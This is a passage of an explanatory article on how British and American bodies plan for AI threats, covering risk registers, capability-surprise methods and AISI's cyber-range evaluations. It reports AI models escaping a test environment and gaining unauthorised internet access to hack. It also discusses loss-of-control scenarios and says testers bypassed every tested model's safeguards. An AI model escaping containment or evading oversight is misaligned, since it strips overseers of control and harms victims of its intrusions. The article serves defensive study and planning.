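# How governments and defence bodies plan for emerging AI threats: resilience, scenarios and capability surprises

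## What governments are preparing for, and who does the preparing

Planning for emerging AI threats is a branch of national security and emergency planning that aims to protect a country against harms that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause or make worse. Planners have to start before anyone knows what form those harms will take or when they will come. They work in cabinet offices, defence ministries, intelligence agencies and a few specialist testing institutes, most of them only a few years old. Much of their method comes from older planning for wars and epidemics, for which governments already write scenarios, rehearse them around a table and keep emergency plans on file. AI makes the timing unusually hard to guess. A capability surprise occurs when a new ability, or a new use of an old one, appears before those it threatens have prepared for it.

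### The technology in brief

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a program that gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of data, whereas a conventional program follows rules that engineers write by hand. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, writing software and answering questions about virology. Recent American documents may call AI "super intelligence" because President Trump told federal agencies to do so in September 2026, when he also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

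An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a long task with little human supervision. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the UK's Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete alone. In March 2024 the best models could complete software tasks that would take a skilled person about four minutes. By February 2026 they could complete tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, a doubling roughly every three months. The office cautions that the measure covers one kind of work and counts a task as within a model's ability even if the model completes it only about half the time.

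An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it privately and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. A company with a closed model keeps the weights private and runs the model on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer.

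### Four kinds of threat

The most immediate threat is AI-aided cyberattack. In November 2026 attackers struck the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's benefits and state pensions. While investigations were still under way, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes him telling a parliamentary committee that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Burnham gave no absolute numbers, and reports can rise because victims have learned what to look for as well as because attacks have increased.

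The worry about AI-aided biological weapons is that a model could coach a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, which takes practical skill that few people have. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), includes this danger among its main concerns and cites OpenAI's June 2025 warning that the company's future models would carry a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development. In May 2025, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Planning for this threat relies largely on test results and developers' warnings, which are weaker evidence than an attack under investigation would provide.

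A third threat is that a rival state suddenly gains a military or intelligence advantage. The clearest illustration is "Take-Off", the most extreme of five fictional futures that the Government Office for Science wrote for 2030. In it, AI systems take over AI research and improve very fast from 2029. The United States controls the leading systems, China is close behind, and even a small lead could leave an adversary "blind and defenceless through cyberwarfare". Britain gets limited access to the best systems through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, several months after the US government does, and loses much of its influence. The scenario suggests that a middle-sized country can also need to plan for an ally's sudden lead.

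Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, gained unauthorised access to the internet and used it for hacking. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS described this as the first publicly known incident of its kind. The models' actions were limited in scope and duration, and the larger fear is of systems that people could not bring back under control. In a November 2026 letter to Burnham, quoted by Byrne, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. It added that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s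 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

These categories overlap in practice. OpenAI's models were both out of control and hacking. A defender who sees only the intrusion may not know at first whether it came from a criminal, a foreign intelligence service or an out-of-control AI agent.

### Why ordinary threat assessment fits badly

Intelligence analysts traditionally judge a military threat by asking what an adversary can do and what it intends to do. Building most weapons leaves visible evidence of what the adversary can do. A missile programme needs factories, test ranges and a large workforce, and satellites can photograph much of this years before the missile enters service.

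Private companies develop frontier AI. CNAS argues that a handful of them hold the technical expertise and that the US government is trying to catch up. It says the government relies on companies to share information voluntarily, which will probably be insufficient as they come to have more to lose by being open. The companies lack the national security expertise to manage the risks and have little commercial reason to do so.

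There is often no weapons programme for satellites to photograph. Developers train a model to be good at many things at once, and dangerous abilities develop alongside useful ones. A model that has learned to find and repair flaws in software has learned much of what it needs to exploit them. Even its developers may not know how far such an ability goes until they test the finished model. This is why governments have put so much emphasis on pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release. Testing is an imperfect substitute for satellite surveillance because testers mostly find what they think to look for. The Government Office for Science also expects evaluation to become harder as systems become more capable.

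New abilities in closed AI models later spread to open-weight models, which anyone can download. The AI Security Institute compared the two kinds of model on cyber tasks and found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Defence planners can use this gap as a rough estimate of how long they have between the release of a closed model with a new cyber skill and the release of an open model with a similar one. The estimate is rough because large models need expensive hardware and test scores do not translate directly into successful attacks. Even so, a few months is short compared with the time most public projects take to go from deciding on a protective measure to having it in place.

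The question about intentions is also hard to answer. No embassy can report on the intentions of a criminal using a downloaded model, and a loss-of-control incident may involve no human attacker.

Some traditional intelligence methods still work. Training a frontier model takes chips, data centres and electricity in quantities that are hard to hide, and a state that wants swarms of AI-controlled drones still has to build the drones. An analyst can tell from these signs that somebody is building something large, but not what the finished model will be able to do. CNAS, a think tank, argues that most early rules will have to rest on projections because good evidence comes late, and waiting for full evidence would leave too little time to develop defences. It also warns against policies "built solely on speculative fears". Much of the planner's skill lies in avoiding both waiting too long and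 acting on speculation alone.

### Who does what in Britain

Britain reorganised this work in 2026, so documents only a few months old can name the wrong department. Until July, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led on AI policy and housed the AI Security Institute. The government then broke DSIT up. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, the adoption of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, while other functions went to the departments responsible for business and for culture.

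The Cabinet Office supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the other departments. It also leads national emergency planning and publishes the National Risk Register, the public list of serious risks the country prepares for. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include loss of control. The minister Dan Jarvis's answer, reproduced on Parallel Parliament as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that the 2025 register treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a lasting pressure that does harm over years. An acute risk, by contrast, is a single event that needs an emergency response. Jarvis added that DSIT kept a separate AI risk register, which did include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office did not mention that register when it announced where DSIT's work would go.

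By October 2026 officials were also planning for sudden emergencies caused by AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the major incidents that governments are set up to handle. Political responsibility for AI has also moved to the centre of government. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet, a new AI Taskforce leads overall strategy, and on 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair.

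Two specialist bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Government Office for Science, supply much of the knowledge. The institute tests advanced models and researches how to make them safer. It has more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). It relies heavily on developers' goodwill. In November 2026, Burnham was still asking companies to be open about their models and offering them the institute's help with evaluation. The Government Office for Science advises ministers on scientific evidence and runs the government's foresight work, including the scenarios for 2030, which it wrote with the institute and DSIT.

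The Ministry of Defence prepares the armed forces to use AI and to face opponents who use it. It has its own research laboratory and a futures staff that publishes a long-range survey, *Global Strategic Trends*.

### Who does what in the United States and elsewhere

The US National Security Council brings departments together to advise the president and agree on a common policy. The Pentagon buys and fields military AI and plans against its use by adversaries. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it has a direct interest in models that can break into computers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models and is the main technical point of contact for AI companies. In 2025 CNAS urged the government to make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and fund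 it properly. It also proposed that the National Security Council and the White House science office together run a working group on AI and national security.

In June 2026 President Trump gave the security agencies a larger role with an executive order inviting developers to let those agencies examine their most cyber-capable models during a 30-day window before release. The scheme is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Mullick's *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* (2026) reports that the same order created classified benchmarks for advanced models. Within a week, Trump issued a memo directing national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta reported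 in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

The arrangement still depends on cooperation with the industry. When the White House announced an accord with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised the policy of working with them instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In October, Trump announced another body, a "Super Intelligence Force", meant to keep America ahead in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

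Canada set up an AI safety institute in 2024 to research and test advanced models. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, a binding EU law. China's Cyberspace Administration requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public.

### Two approaches

All these bodies have limited money and limited attention from ministers, and they can spend both in two broad ways.

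One approach is to imagine particular futures. Officials write scenarios, which are coherent accounts of what could happen, and use them to test plans rather than to predict. They pick out the threats that look most serious and build targeted preparation, meaning measures against one foreseen threat that do little against others. For example, they might stockpile a drug that treats a single disease.

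The other is to build resilience, which is the ability to absorb a shock, keep essential functions running and recover, whatever the cause. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. Better defences and tested backups would help against a criminal gang, a hostile state or an escaped agent, so officials do not need to know in advance which one is coming.

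Scenario planning and resilience overlap. The Government Office for Science recommends its scenarios partly as a way to check whether a plan would survive shocks that nobody anticipated. Budgets also mix the two. The Prime Minister's Office describes £500 million of new money as being for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but does not divide the sum between them. Still, money and ministers' time spent on one approach cannot be spent on the other, and the choice matters most when an AI capability advances suddenly. A government may then face a threat that its scenarios described but placed years later, one that they left out, or one strong enough to overwhelm its general defences. Planners have to settle how each approach would fare in those conditions.

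## Deciding which threats to prepare for

No government can prepare for every threat that AI might create, so officials have to choose, and two established methods can help them. The US Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, designed one in 2008 to stop new enemy capabilities from catching the Pentagon unprepared. Analysts take a possible threat through five steps, and at the end a senior official decides what to do about it. The British government uses the other for national emergency planning, where officials score each risk for likelihood and impact, then compare the scores.

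### Why warnings fail

The Defense Science Board's *Capability Surprise Volume I* (2009) begins by reviewing eighteen events that had surprised the United States, from Pearl Harbor in 1941 to China's anti-satellite missile test in 2007. The others include Sputnik, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the roadside bombs of the Iraq war. The board concluded that in nearly every case someone had foreseen the event. Leaders sometimes took a risk knowingly. Otherwise they overlooked the warning because it looked no more convincing than hundreds of others, or because ignoring it was easier than acting on it. The board decided that the usual failure was in choosing which possibilities to prepare for, and how far to prepare.

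One of its examples of delay is the atomic bomb. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Roosevelt first responded by spending $6,000 a year on studying the problem. The board estimates that the United States lost two years before it began the effort that became the Manhattan Project.

The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The board's table gives a cause and a result for each event but does not identify who foresaw it. For nine of the eighteen events, the cause includes a phrase such as "failure to imagine" or "too little imagination", which seems to conflict with the conclusion that imagination was rarely the problem. Both could be true if an analyst imagined the attack and the people in charge did not. A larger problem is that the board looked only at surprises that happened. Anyone who searches thousands of old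 forecasts after a disaster will probably find one that fits. Because the board did not count the warnings that came to nothing, officials cannot use its review to estimate what share of warnings deserve action.

### Known surprises and surprising surprises

The board divided surprises into two kinds. A known surprise is a threat for which there is clear evidence but which the country has done too little about. The three it named were cyberattack, attacks on satellites and nuclear weapons. It considered biological weapons but left them out because it was concentrating on threats to military operations. The board said the country had done too little because the problems are hard and expensive to fix, nobody knows how much protection is enough, and organisations dislike exposing their own weaknesses. It also observed that the country "has not been hurt badly enough yet".

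A surprising surprise is a threat that someone foresaw but that was lost among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities. The evidence for such threats is weaker, and no country could afford to pursue them all. More warnings would make this problem worse by adding to the possibilities.

For known surprises, the board wanted the Secretary of Defense to set measurable goals and deadlines, and to order exercises in which forces operate with badly damaged networks or satellites. It also wanted a way to decide which surprising surprises to prepare for.

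By these definitions, AI-aided cyberattack is now a known surprise, and loss of control has been moving towards the same category. In October 2025 the head of Britain's Security Service (MI5), Ken McCallum, spoke publicly of "potential future risks" from AI systems that might evade human control. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 quoted him and reported that experts disagreed about whether and when AI systems that actively undermine human control would become a significant risk. Six months later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, which gave planners firmer evidence than a forecast.

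The board also identified three ways an adversary can create a surprise: adapting a new technology, putting a familiar one into service faster than expected, or finding a new use for equipment it already has. *Capability Surprise Volume II* (John and Stein, 2010) states that the mere existence of a new technology rarely surprises armed forces, while novel uses and unexpected speed do so more often.

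AI offers examples of both kinds of surprise. Criminals with only basic technical skills have used Claude, Anthropic's commercial AI model, for large-scale extortion, a new use of an existing product, according to The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). The speed at which open-weight models catch up with closed ones could produce the other kind. Still, the board's low estimate of surprise from new technology may not hold for AI, because a finished model can surprise even its developers.

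### The five steps, applied to an AI threat

The board's sifting method has five steps. Suppose, for example, that analysts worry that criminals will use an open-weight model to break into the control systems of water companies that supply naval ports.

The process starts with scanning and sifting. Analysts survey a wide field cheaply and pick out the few developments that seem most worrying. The board advised them to follow the most inventive researchers and institutions, and the links between them, because ideas travel through those networks. It listed four things to do with each development:

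- put it aside and look again later;
- follow its commercial progress;
- do more research to clarify a weak signal; or
- study it in depth.

In this case, a new closed model turns out to be good at finding flaws in industrial control software. The AI Security Institute's recent figures suggest that an open-weight model could match it in four to seven months. The analysts choose an in-depth study.

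The next step is capability projection, in which specialists work out what an adversary could do with the technology. A red team, a group that plays the adversary, takes the best open-weight model available, removes its safeguards, gives it hacking tools and sets it to attack a replica of a water company's control system. It then repeats the trial with the new closed model, to estimate what criminals may be able to download in a few months. The board's test at this stage was "Can this really be done?" Although capability testing has weaknesses of its own, a useful answer would include how often the attack succeeds, what it costs and how much human skill it still needs.

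Net assessment compares the projected threat with the defences. At this stage the board asked: "Can they really use this and, if so, will it make a difference?" The planners find that the port stores enough water for three days, while rebuilding the company's control systems would take several weeks. The staff who once ran the pumps by hand have retired. The board had three categories for the result: defences that are good enough, evidence too weak to justify more than watching, and a serious gap, which is where this case belongs.

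Options analysis compares ways to close the gap. The port could store more water. The company could train staff to run the pumps by hand, disconnect its most exposed systems from the internet, or use AI to find and fix flaws before criminals find them. Officials could also ask the developer of the closed model to delay its release, but a foreign developer could still publish an open model with the same capability. The board wanted an independent team to make the comparison because it had found that, at the Pentagon, a proposal's champion usually analysed the alternatives and the proposal usually won.

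The final product is a decision package for the department's leaders. It contains the recommendation, the rejected alternatives, a rough cost and timetable, and a list of the organisations that would do the work. In this case the recommendation might be to spend three months training in manual operation and then disconnect the exposed systems.

Analysts in this example began with one narrow threat and ended with a measure, manual operation, that would also help after a software failure or sabotage. Studying a particular future can therefore lead to general resilience. Finishing in time is harder, because all five steps and the protective measure itself would have to fit into a few months for the port to be ready, and the board complained that ordinary Pentagon procurement runs on development cycles of 10 to 20 years.

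The method is also less suited to projecting loss of control. A red team can study how a foreign navy or a criminal gang behaves, but even the developers of a runaway model may not understand its behaviour.

### The warning office and the AI Futures Steering Committee

The board found that the Pentagon of 2008 had some parts of this process but nobody responsible for joining them together. It proposed a Capability Assessment, Warning and Response Office to run the whole process. The office would have a small permanent staff, with specialists on rotation from industry, universities and government laboratories. Its director would have one deputy from the intelligence agencies and another from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers. The office could build prototypes and take its recommendations directly to the Secretary of Defense.

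The board expected the office to be unpopular because it would often report other people's failures. It wrote that "much of the Department will see it as their duty to marginalize" the office, and so it asked for a protected budget. The Pentagon does not appear to have set up an office with that name and remit, so the five steps are a reasonable design but have no record of results as a complete system.

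Congress has since given part of the job, for AI alone, to a committee. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual law on defence policy, required the Secretary of Defense to establish an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair it. The committee deals with AI more advanced than the systems that existed when Congress passed the act, including artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

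The committee has to forecast how such AI might develop and assess what rival states are doing with it. It must also propose how the armed forces should adopt and govern these systems, including how people would remain able to override them. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. It is unclear whether the committee has met.

Formally, the committee has the access to top leaders that the board considered essential. But its co-chairs also help run the rest of the department, and its duties cover the adoption of AI as well as the threats from it. A report to Congress cannot replace the continuous scanning the board had in mind.

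### How Britain scores a risk

British officials regularly assess risks in a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publish an external version, the National Risk Register. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

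To score a risk, officials first write a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible version of the event to plan for. They leave out highly unlikely extremes. Experts from industry, universities, charities and local services then challenge the assessment, partly to guard against groupthink.

Officials then estimate how likely the event is over five years for accidents and natural hazards, or over two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. A chance below 0.2% scores 1, 0.2–1% scores 2, 1–5% scores 3, 5–25% scores 4 and over 25% scores 5.

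Assessors also score impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). They consider harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The score depends mainly on the most severe consequences. Officials plot likelihood and impact on a grid, where a future pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

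The choice of scenario matters a great deal. Before Covid-19, officials assumed that a plan for pandemic influenza would overlap considerably with a plan for other respiratory diseases. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later criticised the narrow focus on influenza. The Cabinet Office has since replaced the influenza scenario with one that covers a wider range of possible pandemics.

Choosing which version of a threat to score would be even harder for AI. A mild loss-of-control event, in which a model escapes a test and people soon contain it, has already happened. The likelihood of another in the next five years must be well above 25%, and its impact might be minor. A system that people could never bring back under control would be catastrophic, but experts disagree about whether one will ever exist. Officials would have to decide which of these events they were scoring before an entry called "loss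 of control" could mean much.

### Why AI has no score of its own

The register covers acute risks, but in 2025 the government listed AI as a chronic risk. In a parliamentary answer titled *Climate Change*, Dan Jarvis (2025) explained that the register covers discrete emergencies that could happen in the next two to five years, and that officials consider how longer-term trends might change the likelihood and impact of those emergencies.

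The UK government's separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. Officials did not score their likelihood because they judged that conventional probability estimates work poorly for widespread problems with no clear beginning or end. Instead, they reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another.

The entry on AI covers biased decisions, lost jobs, fraud, disinformation and concentrated corporate power. It also links AI to two acute risks, because AI could make cyberattacks more sophisticated and frontier models might help someone design a biological weapon. It does not mention loss of control. The government planned to publish a new analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029.

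The chronic label makes sense for many AI risks, such as a gradual weakening of the job market, which would not prompt an emergency response when it began. But an AI agent spreading through hospital computers, or an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, would be a sudden event requiring an emergency response. Both fit the government's own definition of an acute risk.

Officials deal with this overlap by treating AI as something that makes other emergencies worse. The UK government now requires the department responsible for each acute risk to show how chronic risks, including AI, affect it. The government says AI can automate cyberattacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and allows less skilled people to launch them.

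The July 2026 register has seven new risks. In reporting them, Defence Online (2026) noted that AI is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. One of the new risks is a cyberattack on the water supply. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a scenario in which an attacker plants destructive software in a water company's control systems, the company can no longer see or control its operations, and recovery takes months. Others include attacks on data infrastructure, interference in democracy and "digital resilience failure", which draws on lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024. None of the seven is specifically an AI event, and the government still classes AI as a chronic risk.

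A good argument for this approach is that a water company without working controls needs the same tankers and engineers whether or not its attacker used AI. The approach works less well when AI changes the response needed. If an AI agent has copied itself to computers in several countries, responders have to know how to find the copies, who has the authority to shut them down and whether the developer can help. A plan for an ordinary cyberattack may not cover this.

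### The separate AI risk register

DSIT's register was meant to cover AI more fully. The department set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to identify and assess AI risks, Lord Vallance told the House of Lords in an answer published on Parallel Parliament. The team owned the register. In February 2024 the minister Saqib Bhatti said in another answer published there that the team also monitored the risks and found someone in government to take responsibility for each one, while DSIT handled measures that cut across departments.

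Ministers have said much less about what the register contains. When an MP asked in early 2024 how many risks were in it, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology gave no number but said that publication would begin that spring. In December 2024, after a change of government, a peer was still asking whether ministers intended to introduce it. In a February 2026 answer on Parallel Parliament, Jarvis confirmed that the register included loss-of-control scenarios and described it as covering "the full spectrum of AI risks", from national security and defence to the economy and society.

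The register does not appear to be public. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed scenario could help an attacker. But hospitals, councils and power companies use the National Risk Register to decide what to prepare for, and they cannot plan around scenarios they have not seen. Outside experts also cannot challenge the register's scores, if it has any. After DSIT's break-up in July 2026, it is also unclear who keeps the register up to date.

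### When assessors disagree tenfold

Even if AI were on the main register, assessors could still disagree about how seriously to take it. Suppose two of them score the risk that criminals will use an AI agent to disable hospital computers across the country within two years. They both rate the impact 4, or "significant", but one puts the likelihood at 8% and the other at 0.8%. There is no long record of similar attacks to show which estimate is closer.

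On the register's scale, the first assessor's estimate scores 4 for likelihood and the second's scores 2. A score of 4 would place the event beside severe space weather and digital resilience failure, which the government counts among the country's most significant risks. A score of 2 would place it below heatwaves and major flooding, which have the same impact score and a likelihood of 3. A reader who saw only one grid would not know that the assessors disagreed.

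In the middle of the scale, the top of each band is five times the bottom, so a tenfold disagreement between assessors always moves an event by at least one band. It can move the event by two, depending on where the estimates fall relative to the band boundaries. For example, estimates of 20% and 2% are one band apart, but estimates of 8% and 0.8% are two bands apart.

Asking for the cost of each protective measure makes the disagreement easier to manage. Suppose the hospital attack would cause £5 billion of damage and a measure would prevent it completely. The first assessor should be willing to spend up to £400 million, which is 8% of £5 billion, and the second up to £40 million. Both would buy a £20 million system of offline backups, and both would reject a £600 million rebuild. Their disagreement matters only for measures that cost between £40 million and £400 million. Real measures usually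 remove only part of a risk, which lowers both spending limits, but the reasoning is the same. For the same reason, the American board's options analysis would be a useful addition to the British scores.

In an Australian exercise reported by The Strategist, 64 specialists in AI and governance scored five AI threats directly, using a version of the British method. They gave a 40–50% chance that AI would cause harm within five years by giving more people access to dangerous capabilities, such as the means to build biological weapons or carry out advanced cyberattacks. They expected this harm to be between 201 and 1,000 deaths, or A$2–20 billion in damage, each year. They put the chance of harm from loss of control at 10–20%. The article concluded that loss of control was comparable to a pandemic on the British register.

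That comparison is less reliable than it sounds because the two percentages measure different things. The likelihood figures are for any harm above a low threshold of about nine deaths or A$20 million, while the British figure for a pandemic is for a reasonable worst case in which half the population falls ill. An event that kills a dozen people is much more likely than one that kills thousands. People who choose to specialise in AI risk may also be more worried than other experts.

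MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes if current trends continued. On the British scale, any chance above 5% scores at least 4, which puts it in the top two bands. If most AI risks fall in those bands, likelihood scores will do little to help officials choose between them.

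The periods over which likelihood is assessed also cause problems. If the length of software tasks that models can complete kept doubling at the pace METR measured, it would double eight times in the two years that the British method uses to assess the likelihood of malicious acts. An assessor would in effect be estimating how criminals will use models that nobody has built yet.

### What a ranked list leaves out

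Another objection to scoring threats applies even when every score is right. *Strategic surprise in the 21st century* (Coyne, Bassi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, argues that governments judge threats one at a time when the worst damage comes from combinations. Officials give money and attention to the top items on a list and may miss several moderate problems that would overwhelm them if they arrived together. Risks that belong to no single department are especially easy to put off.

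One of their examples is NotPetya, malicious software released in 2017 and attributed to Russia. It was aimed at Ukraine but spread through company networks and disrupted shipping and manufacturing around the world. A list with separate entries for cyberattacks, port closures and supply shortages would have covered every part of that event but not how one led to the next.

AI strengthens this argument because a single new model can make several attacks more likely at the same time. Suppose officials give a 10% chance to an attack on the water supply and a 10% chance to an attack on data centres. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 1%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that someone releases an open-weight model with strong hacking skills, and that each attack has a 40% chance if this happens and a 2.5% chance if it does not. Each attack is still 10% likely overall, so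 the ranked list does not change, but the chance of both rises to about 3.3%. The harm from both could also be more than twice as great as from one, because both victims would need the same small group of cyber specialists.

The Strategist's *Five Eyes, ASIO warnings are not separate. Nor should our response be* argues that even if Australia's separate systems for cyber security, counter-terrorism, foreign interference and AI were each well run, threats that cross between them would still need a joint response. It adds that rapid progress in AI can make assumptions about cyber risk out of date within months.

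Coyne and colleagues recommend that governments ask which combinations of pressures could overwhelm them, and where coordination would fail first. They propose a small intelligence team to trace how one crisis could set off another, and national exercises in which several emergencies happen at once. They also suggest judging governments less on how accurately they forecast and more on how quickly they combine information, make decisions and recover.

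Defenders of the ranked list reply, with good reason, that there are too many combinations of risks to study. The British register's 87 standalone risks produce 3,741 possible pairs and 105,995 possible groups of three. Someone still has to decide which of those deserve attention, which is the Defense Science Board's sifting problem on a larger scale. Coyne and colleagues accept that governments have to set priorities, but they object to relying on a single ranked list as a complete picture of risk.

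The British system is more than a list of risks. It includes eight linked scenarios, and officials have to consider how AI and other chronic risks affect each emergency. The UK government says that it also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. Still, a list can make a named official answerable for each risk, and Parliament can ask that person what has been done, whereas officials can much more easily avoid responsibility for an interaction between four departments.

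Planners can keep the list and add a few combinations of risks to it. The best candidates are risks that share a cause, such as the release of a powerful open-weight model, and risks that require the same scarce resource to handle. A government might find that its plans for a water attack, a hospital attack and an escaped AI agent all rely on the same few dozen people at the National Cyber Security Centre. Each plan could look sound by itself, and officials would see the shortage only when they read the three together.

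## Measuring what new models can do and getting warning in time

Officials cannot score a threat until they know the ability behind it exists. They may learn of it from the company that trained the model, from intelligence on a rival state, or from the victims of an attack. But companies choose what to disclose, and a warning from victims comes too late. By evaluating models before deployment, a government can check for such abilities itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, CAISI, does similar work under voluntary agreements with developers.

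### One evaluation, step by step

Testers first need access to the model. AISI had a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on 17 November, which left little time to act on anything the testers found.

AISI ran the model without the safeguards that normally make it refuse to help with hacking. This shows what the model could do for someone who stole it or got round its safeguards. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states that every system AISI had tested could be bypassed in some way. It also reports progress, as the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way past a model's rules rose from minutes to several hours between model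 generations.

The next step is to set the model tasks. In a "capture the flag" task, it has to find and exploit a weakness in one target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a whole simulated network, in which the model has to chain many steps together. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and a weak route that its designers planted for models to find. The new range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no planted route. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

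GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes, but if its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

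Testers then compare the model with human experts. AISI has timed experts on over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, took 10 minutes 22 seconds on a task that AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours. Some news coverage of Zero Energy compared the model's fastest run, 5 hours 18 minutes, with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. A fair comparison would need professional hackers to attack the same network.

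The hardest step is judging how much the model would help a real attacker. AISI found that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. It said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", OpenAI's highest category for cyber capability. But Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders, no cloud systems and no real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test is therefore strong evidence that the models can move through a well-protected network on their own once inside, but it provides little evidence about whether they could break in from outside or avoid being caught. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools or more computing power might take the models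 further.

An attacker would also need a model without safeguards. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would be available to download between March and June 2027. An open-weight model that can solve the range could come sooner, because the older GPT-6 Astra also solved it.

The last step is to turn test results into advice. AISI's trends report describes capabilities but makes no policy recommendations, and most of what the institute tells ministers in private is not published. The NCSC turns the institute's findings into guidance. On 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Test results have also prompted officials to try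 frontier models in the government's own cyber defence, as *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes.

Organisations outside government got this warning two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, when the older GPT-6 Astra was already widely used. A test can give early warning only if it is ready before the model is finished.

### The record of forecasts

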